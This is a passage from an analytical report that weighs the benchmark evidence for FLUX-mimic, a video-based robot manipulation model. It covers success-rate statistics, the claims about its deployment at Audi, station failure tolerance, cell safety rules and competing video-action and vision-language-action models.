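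The other three leads over the single-task policy are more convincing. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, would occur about 0.3% of the time for fixture insertion, 2% for kitting and 4% for control unit assembly. These figures come from the same kind of calculation as the one for the video loss.

Only the first of these results would pass a stricter standard on its own. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) adjusts for the number of comparisons, because testing more pairs of policies makes at least one false alarm more likely. Three policies form three pairs, so a difference counts only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than about 1.7% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. With all four tasks combined, though, FLUX-mimic succeeded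 in 65 of 78 rollouts and the single-task policy in 41, a gap much too large to attribute to chance.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, found that the median number of rollouts per task has stayed near 20 since 2024. That is too few for most of the comparisons researchers want to make. Abuelsamen calculates that estimating a success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 rollouts, and *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends the same number. The Toyota team ran 50 per task on its physical robots.

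These calculations ignore differences between starting arrangements. Each arrangement of the control unit had only four rollouts, and a policy may succeed nearly every time from one position and fail nearly every time from another. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding policies, both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. A policy that failed whenever the control unit faced one particular way, and succeeded otherwise, would still score 80% in a test like the November one, but it would fail on most units if most arrived on the line facing that way.

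### Hands and grippers

On the Trossen robot, FLUX-mimic lost its lead:

| Task | Model | Franka, hands | Trossen, grippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control unit assembly | FLUX-mimic | 85% | 50% |
| Control unit assembly | π0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Fixture insertion | FLUX-mimic | 85% | 70% |
| Fixture insertion | π0.5 | 30% | 60% |
| Average of the two | FLUX-mimic | 85% | 60% |
| Average of the two | π0.5 | 15% | 60% |

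Chisari and colleagues suggest that π0.5 does better on Trossen because most of its earlier demonstrations came from robots with two-finger grippers. What it learned about control would then carry over to Trossen, but not to a many-jointed hand. This explanation is plausible, especially since π0.5 had to learn its new action layer from the benchmark demonstrations alone.

However, the explanation accounts only for π0.5's 45-point gain between the two robots, not for FLUX-mimic's 25-point loss. The grippers may be worse tools for these jobs, or the Trossen model may have had less useful training data. The platforms were also at different locations and used different commands. The policy specified where the hand should go on Franka, but the angle of each joint on Trossen. Testing both models on Franka arms with two-finger grippers would show how much the hand itself matters.

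Each model succeeded in 24 of 40 rollouts, but a sample this small is compatible with either being about 20 points better. For a factory that already uses grippers, these results give no reason to prefer FLUX-mimic to π0.5. They are much stronger evidence for using FLUX-mimic with dexterous hands, which are also the product mimic sells.

### From one hour of demonstrations to 32

To find out how much practice FLUX-mimic needs, the researchers trained it and both rivals on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours of kitting demonstrations with the Franka robot. All three models received the same recordings for each amount, and each larger set contained all of the smaller ones. In this experiment, every model learned only kitting. The researchers then ran 40 rollouts with each trained model, twice as many as in the main benchmark.

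| Demonstrations | FLUX-mimic's successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 of 40 | 45% | 31% to 60% |
| 2 hours | 31 of 40 | 77.5% | 62% to 88% |
| 8 hours | 38 of 40 | 95% | 83% to 99% |
| 32 hours | 37 of 40 | 92.5% | 80% to 97% |

The last column gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with each result. It uses the Wilson interval, which Abuelsamen recommends because it still works when a robot succeeds nearly every time. For *n* rollouts and an observed success rate *p*, the two ends of the interval are

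[2np + z² ± z · √(4np(1 − p) + z²)] / [2(n + z²)]

where z = 1.96 gives 95% confidence. With 31 successes in 40, n is 40 and p is 0.775:

(62 + 3.84 ± 1.96 · √(27.9 + 3.84)) / 87.68 = (65.84 ± 11.04) / 87.68

The lower end is 54.80 / 87.68, or about 62%, and the upper end is 76.88 / 87.68, or about 88%. So after two hours of demonstrations, the robot might fail between one and three times in eight. Chisari and colleagues instead treat every possible true success rate as equally likely before the test, then plot how likely each one is after it. For these numbers, the two methods give nearly the same range.

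The first two hours of demonstrations helped the most. The first hour took FLUX-mimic to 45%, and the second added more than 30 points. The next six hours added 17.5 points, and the 24 after that made no measurable difference. Someone preparing a similar task could therefore stop at about eight hours and work on whatever still causes failures. The best stopping point may be quite different for cables or tight insertions, because the experiment covered only kitting, the task on which FLUX-mimic scored highest.

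With one hour of demonstrations, the single-task policy succeeded in three of 40 rollouts and π0.5 in one. With all 32 hours, they succeeded in 28 and 33. FLUX-mimic's advantage is therefore greatest when demonstrations are scarce. With 32 hours, it succeeded in 37 rollouts, and its lead of four over π0.5 could easily be due to chance.

Chisari and colleagues conclude that FLUX-mimic achieves higher success with a quarter of the demonstrations, because its 95% success rate after eight hours of demonstrations was higher than that of either comparison model after 32. This is well supported for the single-task policy, but π0.5 had 33 successes to FLUX-mimic's 38, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. It is safer to conclude that FLUX-mimic needed at most about a quarter as much data to do roughly as well.

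The saving in data could be considerably larger. With two hours of data, FLUX-mimic had 31 successes, close to the 33 that π0.5 achieved with 16 times as much. These results are consistent with the tenfold saving that mimic-video found in simulation, but 40 rollouts per model are too few to confirm it.

These comparisons count only the demonstrations used to train the policy. FLUX-mimic's backbone had already trained on the entire industrial collection, so even the one-hour model benefited from video of all 32 hours. The experiment shows how well the model performs when someone has filmed a task at length but recorded the robot's actions for only a small part of it, which is useful to a factory that can film its workers cheaply. It did not test how the model performs when only one hour of recordings exists.

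Pretraining on robot demonstrations, like pretraining on video, can reduce the number of demonstrations a new task needs. The Toyota team pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations and then taught it to set a breakfast table. With 15% of the demonstrations of that task, it outperformed a policy trained from scratch on all of them. π0.5 was also pretrained on plenty of robot data, but after one hour of kitting demonstrations it did no better than the single-task policy, which had no robot pretraining. Robot pretraining may save few demonstrations when the new robot has very different hands, which would fit the explanation given for the Trossen results.

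### Thirty minutes of robot data

mimic's July press statement, as Robotics 24/7 reported it, is bolder. It says that FLUX-mimic can adapt to a specific task with "as little as 30 minutes of robot data", depending on the task's difficulty, where earlier approaches needed 30 hours or more. That would be a sixtyfold saving.

The smallest amount tested in the November experiment was an hour of demonstrations, after which the robot failed more often than it succeeded. It would probably do worse after half an hour, which the experiment didn't test. If the kitting recordings average 19 seconds, like the collection as a whole, half an hour is about 95 demonstrations and an hour is about 190.

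The claim could be true in other cases. Moving a rigid box takes less practice than lining up foam covers. "Fine-tuned" may also mean that mimic starts from a policy that already controls the robot and knows similar jobs, whereas the models in the November experiment learned only kitting. The claim also doesn't include a required success rate. Without a named task and a measured result, a customer should treat 30 minutes as the best case. For soft part kitting, the November results suggest planning for two to eight hours if the backbone has already trained on video of the task.

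### How fair was the comparison?

FLUX-mimic had an advantage over π0.5 on the benchmark because its backbone had trained on video of all four tasks, while π0.5's published pretraining included no industrial tasks. Chisari and colleagues disclose both facts.

Whether this is unfair depends on the question. A manufacturer choosing between two systems may not care why one is better, and the ability to learn from video without recorded actions is a main attraction of a video-action model. π0.5 had no comparable way to use the glove recordings in these tests. But the result is much less informative for someone who wants to know whether general video teaches a robot about physics, because footage of the parts used in the tests may account for a large share of the lead. Leaving one benchmark task out of the video pretraining and measuring how much FLUX-mimic's score on that task fell would help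 separate the effect of this footage from that of general video.

The rival models may also have had room to improve. The researchers trained π0.5 using Physical Intelligence's published recipe and describe no search for settings better suited to the dexterous hands. A team that specialised in π0.5 might have got better results.

The test cell had uniform lighting and a uniform background, and Chisari and colleagues deliberately varied only the arrangement of the parts. This makes the comparison between models cleaner, but it doesn't show how they would perform in a changed environment. Such a change can greatly affect performance. A shirt-folding policy tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting positions, but failed all eight attempts from the same positions after the laboratory was reorganised. A video backbone trained on millions of hours of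 varied scenes might well be more robust, but the November evaluation didn't test this.

Largely the same people built and tested FLUX-mimic. Of the paper's 26 authors, 21 work at mimic, including all three who led the work, and the other five work at BMW. BMW's involvement gives the tasks some credibility, since a carmaker has little use for a benchmark that doesn't resemble its own production. It gives less assurance about the scoring, because BMW helped develop the work and wasn't an outside auditor, and the author list doesn't show who operated the robots or judged the rollouts. MoveTheNeedle.news describes the project as a joint test by the two companies, which seems about right.

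Developers can bias a test without meaning to, for example by placing a part slightly more carefully when their own model is about to run. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend that the person judging the robot not know which policy is running, and that the policies alternate within one session. They also advise against letting the people who recorded the demonstrations run the evaluation, because those people know how to set up a scene so that the robot succeeds.

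For each starting arrangement, the Toyota team ran every policy once in random order, and the operator matched the parts to a reference picture laid over the live camera image. A second group then rechecked about 27% of the rollouts and disagreed about success in only 2.3% of them, so judging errors can be small when the criteria are clear. Chisari and colleagues distributed the arrangements evenly, but they don't report hiding the models' identities or randomising their order. A modest bias could explain a lead as small as the one on cable routing, but it could hardly explain a lead of 17 successes to six.

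### Kitting in July and in November

Soft part kitting is the one kind of task with results from both rounds:

| Model | July preview | November, main benchmark | November, trained only on kitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-mimic | 95% | 100% | 92.5% |
| π0.5 | 55% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Single-task flow-matching policy | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The differences between FLUX-mimic's three results are small enough that they could be due to chance. Together, the results suggest that it succeeds more than 90% of the time on this task under test conditions. The single-task policy scored 70% every time.

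π0.5 is the exception. Its score was 20 points higher in the November benchmark than in July and higher still when it trained only on kitting, so FLUX-mimic's lead shrank from 40 points to 25 and then to 10. Chance may account for part of the change. The training was also different. In July, π0.5 learned from the same broad mix of data as FLUX-mimic, while in November the researchers fine-tuned it on the benchmark tasks alone. Concentrating on fewer tasks may have suited it better.

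The July and November rounds may not be strictly comparable, since the July accounts don't establish that the parts, slots and scoring were the same. The November figures are still the better guide to how FLUX-mimic compares with π0.5 at kitting, because they include trial counts and a definition of success. A buyer who has seen only the July announcement would expect FLUX-mimic to outperform a well-trained π0.5 by much more than it likely does.

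### Recovering from a missed grasp

Black Forest Labs attributes the robot's ability to retry after a missed grasp to the backbone rather than the demonstrations. Air Street Press describes the same behaviour in a robot inserting a control unit at Audi's Production Lab.

There is little reason to doubt that the robot retries after a missed grasp. The cause is much less certain, because retrying doesn't require any understanding of failure. After a miss, the fingers are empty and the part is still in the bin, so the scene looks much as it did before the first attempt. Any policy that chooses its next movements from current camera images may therefore try again. The demonstrations may also include retries, either because operators recorded them on purpose or because they missed a part.

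The November evaluation counts completed tasks, not missed grasps, so FLUX-mimic's 20 successes in 20 kitting rollouts don't show whether it never missed a cover or missed often and always recovered. The 30-second limit on each stage leaves time for several attempts.

An operator could measure recovery fairly easily by nudging the part away just as the fingers close, then recording whether the robot grasps it on the next attempt. Running the same test with π0.5 and the single-task policy would show whether FLUX-mimic is unusually good at recovering. To find out whether the skill comes from the video backbone, mimic would also have to remove every recovery from the demonstrations, retrain the policy and see whether the robot still retries a missed grasp.

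## What the Audi deployment involves

The partners have released no success rates for FLUX-mimic's work at Audi, only a few task descriptions, some pictures and statements from people involved in the project. The model's published success rates come from benchmark tests.

### The reported tasks

Black Forest Labs lists four kinds of work that mimic has given FLUX-mimic: placing parts in trays, inserting electronic control units into tight fixtures, joining components, and handling soft materials such as seals and cables. It calls them "real factory use cases" but does not name the factory. Air Street Press places the same tasks at Audi's Production Lab, but its list closely follows Black Forest Labs' wording, so it is weak evidence that all of them took place there.

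In Audi's own statement, Schneider mentions "complex soft-body manipulation work" but doesn't name a particular part. The link to car doors comes from a photo caption in All About Industries, which describes robots assembling doors autonomously at Audi, and from Humanoid.Guide's product page *FLUX-mimic*, which lists door assembly with Audi among the current tests. Neither source specifies which door parts the robots handle.

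The deployment plausibly involves seals, because mimic was already working on them with Audi. In February 2026, RoboHorizon's *Audi Deploys AI-Powered Robotic Hands on Its Production Line* (2026) reported that a two-armed mimic robot was installing sealing strips. The companies announced FLUX-mimic five months later, so this robot may have run an earlier model. RoboHorizon describes the robot as working on Audi's production lines, but it may still have been in trials, since Robotic Gizmos explains that mimic kept its design minimal to "validate its potential".

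The cable test in the November paper also used a door panel, but the carmaker behind that study was BMW, so the test's success rates do not measure how well the robots handle Audi's doors.

Of all these tasks, kitting probably offers the most work for a robot. To supply an assembly line, workers collect parts from containers in an area known as the "supermarket", as Audi explains. They often have to arrange the parts in the order in which the line needs them, so the right part in the wrong slot is still an error. Audi's logistics workers make about a million picks a day, according to Simões (2026), in *Substitutos para humanos?*

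### Why people still do this work

According to *AI @ Audi* (Kühne, 2026), standard automation reaches its limits at Audi when environments and components are complex, processes are highly dynamic, or components vary a lot. Seals and cables meet at least the first condition because they bend.

The partners give different reasons why such work has stayed manual. Schneider says conventional robots could not have done the soft-part work at all. Black Forest Labs says the reasons are largely economic, because premium cars come in so many variants that re-engineering a conventional robot cell for each one costs too much. Both explanations can be true, for different tasks. An engineer can program a robot to insert one type of control unit, but may need a new gripper, fixture and path for the next type. A fixed path fails for soft seals even when there is only one variant.

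FLUX-mimic would reduce the cost of variants only if it needed little extra training for each one. Humanoid.Guide reports that setting up a new task takes a few hours. If every variant counted as a new task and needed two hours of demonstrations, 200 variants would take 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks of an operator's time. If the model could learn from a few variants and handle the rest, the saving would be much larger. The November tests did not compare variants of a part, so they don't show how much training each variant would need.

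Audi is also trying to make the parts easier for machines to handle. Its Next2OEM project, with ten partners, has built a demonstrator in Ingolstadt that produces a car's wiring loom and installs it automatically, using connectors designed for automation. Less than 10% of this work is automated across the industry, according to a January 2026 Audi press release. Redesigned connectors reduce the need for dexterity, but Audi plans to apply the project's results to future vehicles. A robot that can handle ordinary connectors could also work on cars already in production.

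### The Production Lab

Audi says it founded the Production Lab in 2012 because it had found new technologies hard to judge without trying them out. The lab is in Gaimersheim, near the Ingolstadt plant, and has a team of 25 specialists, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Audi makes a quantum leap in AI for quality*. Colleagues from production and logistics join them for individual projects.

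In an interview published by Audi, the lab's head, Henning Löser, describes its job as taking ideas "from first proof of concept to a round-the-clock production process". Löser says large-scale production has to be stable, so it can't accommodate experiments in which 999 attempts might fail before one succeeds. One of the lab's current aims is to replace laborious robot programming with teaching, which is what mimic offers.

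A technology that works in the lab may still never reach the production line. The team developed modular assembly, a new way of organising production, far enough for the specialist departments to evaluate it in depth, but Audi decided against it because a cost analysis showed less benefit than the company had hoped for. FLUX-mimic would presumably have to pass a similar cost analysis.

Löser also says that the lab tests technologies where Audi will later use them, under real production conditions. So when Schneider refers to validating innovations "in real-world production environments", he could be describing the lab's ordinary work, which doesn't necessarily mean that the robots are helping to build cars for customers.

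### What "deployed" means

The July accounts describe the project's status in noticeably different ways:

| Who | Wording |
|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | "tested and deployed at Audi" |
| Schneider, Audi | "has been testing and deploying FLUX-mimic" |
| mimic, in Robotics 24/7 | "already implementing FLUX-mimic" |
| Gravert, mimic | "we want to prove that FLUX-mimic can meet those demands" |
| Air Street Press | "being tested on industrial manipulation at Audi Production Lab" |
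| Humanoid.Guide | "now test it on real production work" |

The demands Gravert refers to include continuous operation and an installation that doesn't take months of engineering. mimic says it and Audi are still "exploring" how far such models can reduce engineering effort and robot training.

News reports do little to settle whether the robots at Audi have moved past testing. Salivio (2026), in *Mimic Robotics launches FLUX-mimic with Audi tests*, writes that Audi has moved beyond evaluation, but also that Audi is using the work to assess whether learning-based robots can take on more tasks. Payne (2026), in *Audi tests Mimic video-based factory automation*, uses "tests" in the headline but writes in the text that mimic is "deploying" the system at Audi's production facilities. Eastmoney's *Black Forest Labs推出机器人模型 进军物理AI领域* (2026) describes tests with manufacturing partners, including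 Audi. Salivio and Payne both rely on Schneider's statement, so neither report independently confirms that the robots have moved past testing.

A company can also describe a robot as deployed before regular production begins. BMW Group, for example, describes its robot projects as moving from concept and laboratory stages to "deployment in the plant" and then to pilot operation.

Audi's other projects illustrate the difference between a laboratory trial, a pilot and series production. The wiring loom demonstrator shows that a process can work. In January 2026, Audi's monitoring software ProcessGuardAIn was in a pilot phase, with two uses at the Neckarsulm paint shop and a planned date for series production. Audi's cloud control system had reached series production and coordinated about 100 robots in a Neckarsulm body shop that builds several hundred car bodies a day over three shifts.

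The evidence clearly indicates that FLUX-mimic has been tested on real production tasks with Audi's Production Lab. It may also have reached a pilot on a production line, but the partners have not named a line, a start date or the number of parts completed. They have published nothing that shows series production, and Gravert's statement suggests that this was still a goal in July.

In October, Audi announced a trial with another supplier, Agile Robots, that overlaps with mimic's work. *Agile Robots testet mobile Humanoide bei Audi* (Christa, 2026) reports that the company is testing two-armed humanoids on wheeled bases in Ingolstadt, where they sort parts for assembly. Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept in the Production Lab, with no published picking speed, error rate or timetable for wider use. The trial suggests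 that Audi had not settled on a single system for handling loose parts. It does not imply that FLUX-mimic failed, since a mobile robot can do jobs that a fixed station can't.

### What the partners have not published

Someone deciding whether to buy a similar station would need several figures that Audi, mimic and Black Forest Labs have not released:

- the number of robots running FLUX-mimic at Audi, and where they are
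- the cycle time, and how it compares with a worker's
- the hours of operation and the number of parts completed
- how often a person has to step in
- the cost of the station, including installation and training
- the effect on jobs

Robot suppliers do sometimes publish such figures. Le Fil Robotique reports that Leju Robotics and the Chinese parts maker Zhaofeng are using 15 humanoids to load machines. The companies report 98% success over about 1,000 hours and more than 60,000 parts. They also disclose that the robots take up to 40 seconds per cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. Nobody outside the companies has audited the results, and the companies do not define success precisely. Still, a buyer can see from these figures that speed is the main problem. The Audi announcements do not include enough information to judge whether the same is true there.

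Schneider's only comment on jobs is that the technology can assist Audi's employees. According to Simões, Audi presents the Agile Robots trial as a way to relieve workers of tiring tasks and move them to supervision and quality control, not as mass replacement. Neither Schneider nor Simões says how many people currently do the work or how many would still be needed.

### How many failures a station can tolerate

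Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a FLUX-mimic station completes one cycle a minute. An eight-hour shift then has 480 cycles:

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Average running time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 24 | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 4.8 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.48 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

At a 95% success rate, a person would have to step in 24 times per shift, and at 99.9%, about once every two shifts. The 61% success rate that FLUX-mimic achieved with cables in the BMW study would mean about 187 failures per shift.

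At a 95% success rate, a worker would spend 48 minutes per shift fixing failures if each took two minutes. That is far less than the eight hours it would take to do the job by hand, but the failures would come at irregular times, so someone would have to stay nearby. MoveTheNeedle.news makes a similar point about the BMW tests, saying that the decision to automate depends on how much time operators spend on interventions as well as on teaching the robot.

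The same success rate can be acceptable at one station and useless at another. A kitting robot that fills trays well ahead of time can stop for two minutes without delaying anyone. A robot fitting seals on a moving line would miss two cars in that time if one arrived every minute, so it would need either a much higher success rate or a worker ready to take over immediately.

These figures also hold only if someone notices every failure. If a robot puts the wrong part in a tray and reports success, the mistake may go unnoticed until a worker reaches for that part, or until it is already in the car. A station might therefore need a separate camera check or a sensor that confirms each clip has closed, and the comparison with manual work should include the cost of that inspection.

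Tasks with many steps need very high reliability at each one. Suppose a door had ten connectors and a robot attached each one correctly 99% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would complete only about 90% of doors without a mistake:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

To reach 99.9% for the whole door, it could fail on only about one connector in 10,000.

Small failure rates also add up across a plant. If robots made all of Audi's million daily picks, they would fail 50,000 times a day at a 95% success rate and 1,000 times a day at 99.9%.

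A test with 20 or 40 attempts can't show that a robot succeeds 99.9% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 successes in a row, or a little over six shifts at one cycle a minute. Audi could learn much more about reliability from a week or two of uninterrupted operation than from the published benchmarks, provided that the station recorded every failure and intervention.

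### Safety rules for the cell

A robot cell has to be safe even when FLUX-mimic produces a wrong movement. The EU's Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) requires the manufacturer to assess the risks, remove them through design where possible, guard against those that remain and warn users about any still left. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess systems that perform safety functions through machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. The international standard ISO 10218, revised in 2025, sets safety requirements for industrial robots in part 1 and for complete robot cells in part 2. The simplest way to meet these requirements is probably to use a separate safety system that can slow or stop the robot whatever FLUX-mimic outputs. Audi has used this kind of protection before. Its *Chameleon tongue and laser scanner* describes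 an assembly trolley whose robots screw panels to the underside of moving cars, while a system with three laser scanners prevents them from touching employees. Audi and mimic have not published the safety design of the FLUX-mimic stations or said whether people can work beside the robots without a fence.

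## Other robot models built from video generators

Unlike FLUX-mimic, FLUX 3 Action is publicly available to download. Black Forest Labs released the 7-billion-parameter robot model in September 2026. NVIDIA's public ranking includes it, so it is the easiest FLUX-based policy to compare with rivals.

### How FLUX 3 Action differs from FLUX-mimic

Black Forest Labs used FLUX 3 to generate robot actions in two ways. In FLUX-mimic, a separate action expert reads features from the video model. FLUX 3 Action denoises future video and future actions together, so each can influence the other at every step.

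Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 Action first on FLUX 3's images, video and sound, then added video paired with actions, and finally fine-tuned the model for a particular robot. The paired data came from video games, films of human hands, handheld grippers and teleoperation of 14 kinds of robot, according to Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026), an AI-written summary of a MarkTechPost article. Most of these kinds of data represent an action with the same 50 numbers, which should help the model transfer what it learns from one robot to another. FLUX-mimic's action data covers far fewer robots, but it involves the car parts that FLUX-mimic has to handle.

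Predicting video and actions together takes a lot of computation, because the network has to process all the future frames at every denoising step. Many such models also use guidance, which runs the network twice per step to make the result follow the instruction more closely. Black Forest Labs reduced this computation through distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the results of a slower one. Its guidance-distilled version runs the network once per step, and its step-distilled version needs only one step.

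The company measured the versions on a B200, an NVIDIA data-centre processor. The success rates are from RoboLab-120, the simulated benchmark behind NVIDIA's ranking:

| Model | Success rate | Computing time per second of motion |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action, guidance-distilled | 42.2% | 48 ms |
| FLUX 3 Action, step-distilled | 37.9% | 15 ms |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 36.8% | 150 ms |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 32 ms |

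Across several processors, the step-distilled version is 1.34 to 2.28 times as fast as π0.5 by this measure, but Black Forest Labs points out that its latency is not lower. On the B200, both models take about 32 ms to compute a chunk, which covers 2.13 seconds of motion for FLUX 3 Action and one second for π0.5. A robot that carries out only the first half-second of each chunk, as FLUX-mimic does, would discard most of the longer plan and gain almost no speed.

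The step-distilled version's success rate drops by about four points, which is modest for this kind of model. Akbari, Zhang and colleagues' *FlashWAM* reports that standard ways of cutting denoising steps substantially reduced performance when a model generated video and actions jointly. The paper attributes this to video and actions using different noise schedules, which methods designed for one kind of data don't account for.

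Le Fil IA reports that FLUX 3 Action's licence, the FLUX Kommunity License, is non-commercial, so a manufacturer would need a separate agreement with Black Forest Labs to use the model in a factory. Sources differ on how much memory it needs. Le Fil IA gives 24 GB of graphics memory for the compressed version and 32 GB for the ordinary one, while NVIDIA's ranking lists 69 GB.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

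RoboLab-120 consists of 120 tasks for a simulated Franka arm, with ten attempts at each in the standard test. Tasks range from simple ones to those with several subtasks, and some require the robot to count objects or understand instructions about where things are. FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 515 of 1,200 attempts, or 42.92%.

The best open model before it was Cosmos 3 Nano, a 16-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA that scored 36.8%. Cosmos 3 also predicts video and actions together. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports that Cosmos 3's training data included 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples. One part of the network reasons in text and guides the part that produces video and actions, so the model isn't purely a video generator.

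FLUX 3 Action had 74 more successes than Cosmos 3 Nano. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by that much only about 0.2% of the time. The step-distilled version's lead is small enough that it could be due to chance.

A blind test on a physical robot gives the simulated results some support. Le Fil IA reports that in the test, run by Positronic Robotics, FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, Cosmos 3 Nano in 27 and π0.5 in 13. The difference of one success between the two video-based models could easily be chance, but chance would produce a lead as large as FLUX 3 Action's over π0.5 only about once in 20,000 such comparisons.

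The summary does not describe the task or how each model was trained for it, and both could matter a great deal. *Introducing PhAIL* describes Positronic's earlier tests, in which a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper moved items from one box to another and the operator did not know which model was running. If the September test used the same setup, π0.5 lost on the kind of hand it was trained on most. That would be stronger evidence for video-based models than FLUX-mimic's lead over π0.5 with dexterous hands. But picking up loose items is easier than most of the work at Audi, so a 93% result there is little evidence of how well a model would handle seals or cables.

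### Two more companies that start from video

Runway, known for its video generators, announced the robot model Praxis-1 in September 2026 and released the weights on 11 November under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters and predicts video and actions together. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports 46.2% on RoboLab-120, slightly above FLUX 3 Action. The difference is 40 successes in 1,200 attempts, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 10% of the time.

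Runway's early partners run the model on a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in work with the humanoid's maker, Noble Machines, the model learned from 30 minutes of examples to clear a disordered pile of planks and succeeded six times out of ten. This result is more informative than mimic's 30-minute claim for FLUX-mimic, but also more sobering, because a robot that fails four times in ten still needs much more work. If the test had only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

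Runway also uses its video models to evaluate robot policies. In *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), it reports that simulating policies inside a video model predicted their real-world results with a correlation of 0.95. A developer could use such a simulation to discard weak versions of a policy before testing them on a physical robot.

Rhoda AI applies the idea more literally by treating robot control itself as a video generation problem in its Direct Video-Action Model. The company emphasises that the system works in closed loop, responding to what happens as the robot moves. The Robot Report put the company's first large funding round at $450 million, about as much as Black Forest Labs has raised in total. FLUX-mimic therefore has well-funded competition from companies that also start from video.

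### Image-and-text models have caught up

π0.5 was a reasonable rival when mimic began its tests, but it is no longer the strongest VLA. On NVIDIA's ranking as it stood on 5 December 2026, the VLA BiMind v0.5 was ahead of both Praxis-1 and FLUX 3 Action. This selection from the ranking also gives each model's success rate on the complex tasks, which involve the most subtasks and reasoning:

| Model | Type | Parameters | All tasks | Complex tasks |
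|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | Not given | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | Not given | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 billion | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | WAM | 27.3 billion | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 7 billion | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | VLA | 6 billion | 39.9% | 32.9% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | WAM | 16 billion | 36.8% | 25.3% |
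| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| DreamZero | WAM | 14 billion | 25.7% | 14.1% |

BiMind's lead over FLUX 3 Action is about as secure as FLUX 3 Action's lead over Cosmos 3 Nano, but BiMind's lead over Praxis-1 could be luck. Still, VLAs can compete with video-based models, even though π0.5 scored only 28%.

Scores also vary much more within each group than between the best models of each. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, has the same number of parameters and scored 5.0%. BiMind's previous version scored 33.3%, almost 16 points below the current one. DreamZero is built on video and has four times as many parameters as π0.5, yet scored slightly lower. Training data and engineering matter a great deal, whatever the backbone.

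Video-based models showed no sign of an advantage on the tasks that NVIDIA classes as procedural, such as stacking objects or turning them over, though they might be expected to do best there if models learn how objects behave from video. BiMind v0.5 succeeded in 43.6% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 40.0% for Praxis-1 and 35.9% for FLUX 3 Action. With 220 attempts per model, BiMind's lead is not conclusive.

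The models at the top of the ranking, AMP1 and SenseNova-RoboRSI, work differently from those built on video generators, using a language model as an agent that directs the robot. AMP1 also receives depth images, which most of the other policies do not, so part of its lead may come from better information about where things are. Cosmic also uses depth images and ties with FLUX 3 Action at 42.3%. It combines a conventional motion planner with networks of only about 350 million parameters.

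General language models have recently made rapid progress at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second across a set of robot benchmarks, ahead of every policy designed specifically for robots. It attributes the acceleration to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

For a factory, the obstacles are time and money. Black Forest Labs tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, and it solved every episode, but each success took more than 16 minutes and cost $13.47, according to Le Fil IA. When Astra did less reasoning and left the movements to FLUX 3 Action, the pair solved 90% of episodes, and each success took eight minutes and cost $8.77. Even that is far too slow for a station that has to finish a part every minute, but it could be useful for rare tasks, such as clearing a jam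 that the usual policy can't.

The ranking also depends on the benchmark. At the start of December, a world action model from the Chinese company Manifold AI ranked first on RoboDojo-Sim, with an average success rate of 36.05%. It was ahead of models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence, as 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reports.

### Experiments that change one ingredient

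Rankings compare finished systems that differ in size, data, computing budget and often in what the robot can see. To find out what video contributes, researchers have to change one factor and keep the others fixed. *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of Runway's September announcement, describes the company's experiment of this kind.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
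|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Cosmos 3 | Whether the starting model had trained on actions | Data, recipe and computing for the final training | 28.1% without, 36.8% with |
| Black Forest Labs, in Le Fil IA | Whether the model had any pretraining | Robot recordings | Under 1% without, 11.6% with |
| Runway, in *Runway Praxis-1* | Web video or robot video in pretraining | 1,000 hours of video | Placement error of 16.1 cm or 16.0 cm |

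NVIDIA's experiment has the tightest controls, but its results don't fully support the company's conclusion. NVIDIA calls them clear evidence that "the improvement comes from the architecture, not just from scale". But both policies came from Cosmos 3 and differed in their earlier training on actions from robots, driving and other sources. The experiment therefore shows that varied action data helps a video-based model, but it doesn't compare video with images and text. Computing was also equal only in the final training, since the better starting model had already received more.

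The weaker of the two policies, which has a large video-based backbone, scored 28.1%, almost exactly the same as π0.5. That model has an image-and-text backbone and a fifth as many parameters, but it had additional action training on demonstrations from many robots, which the weaker policy lacked.

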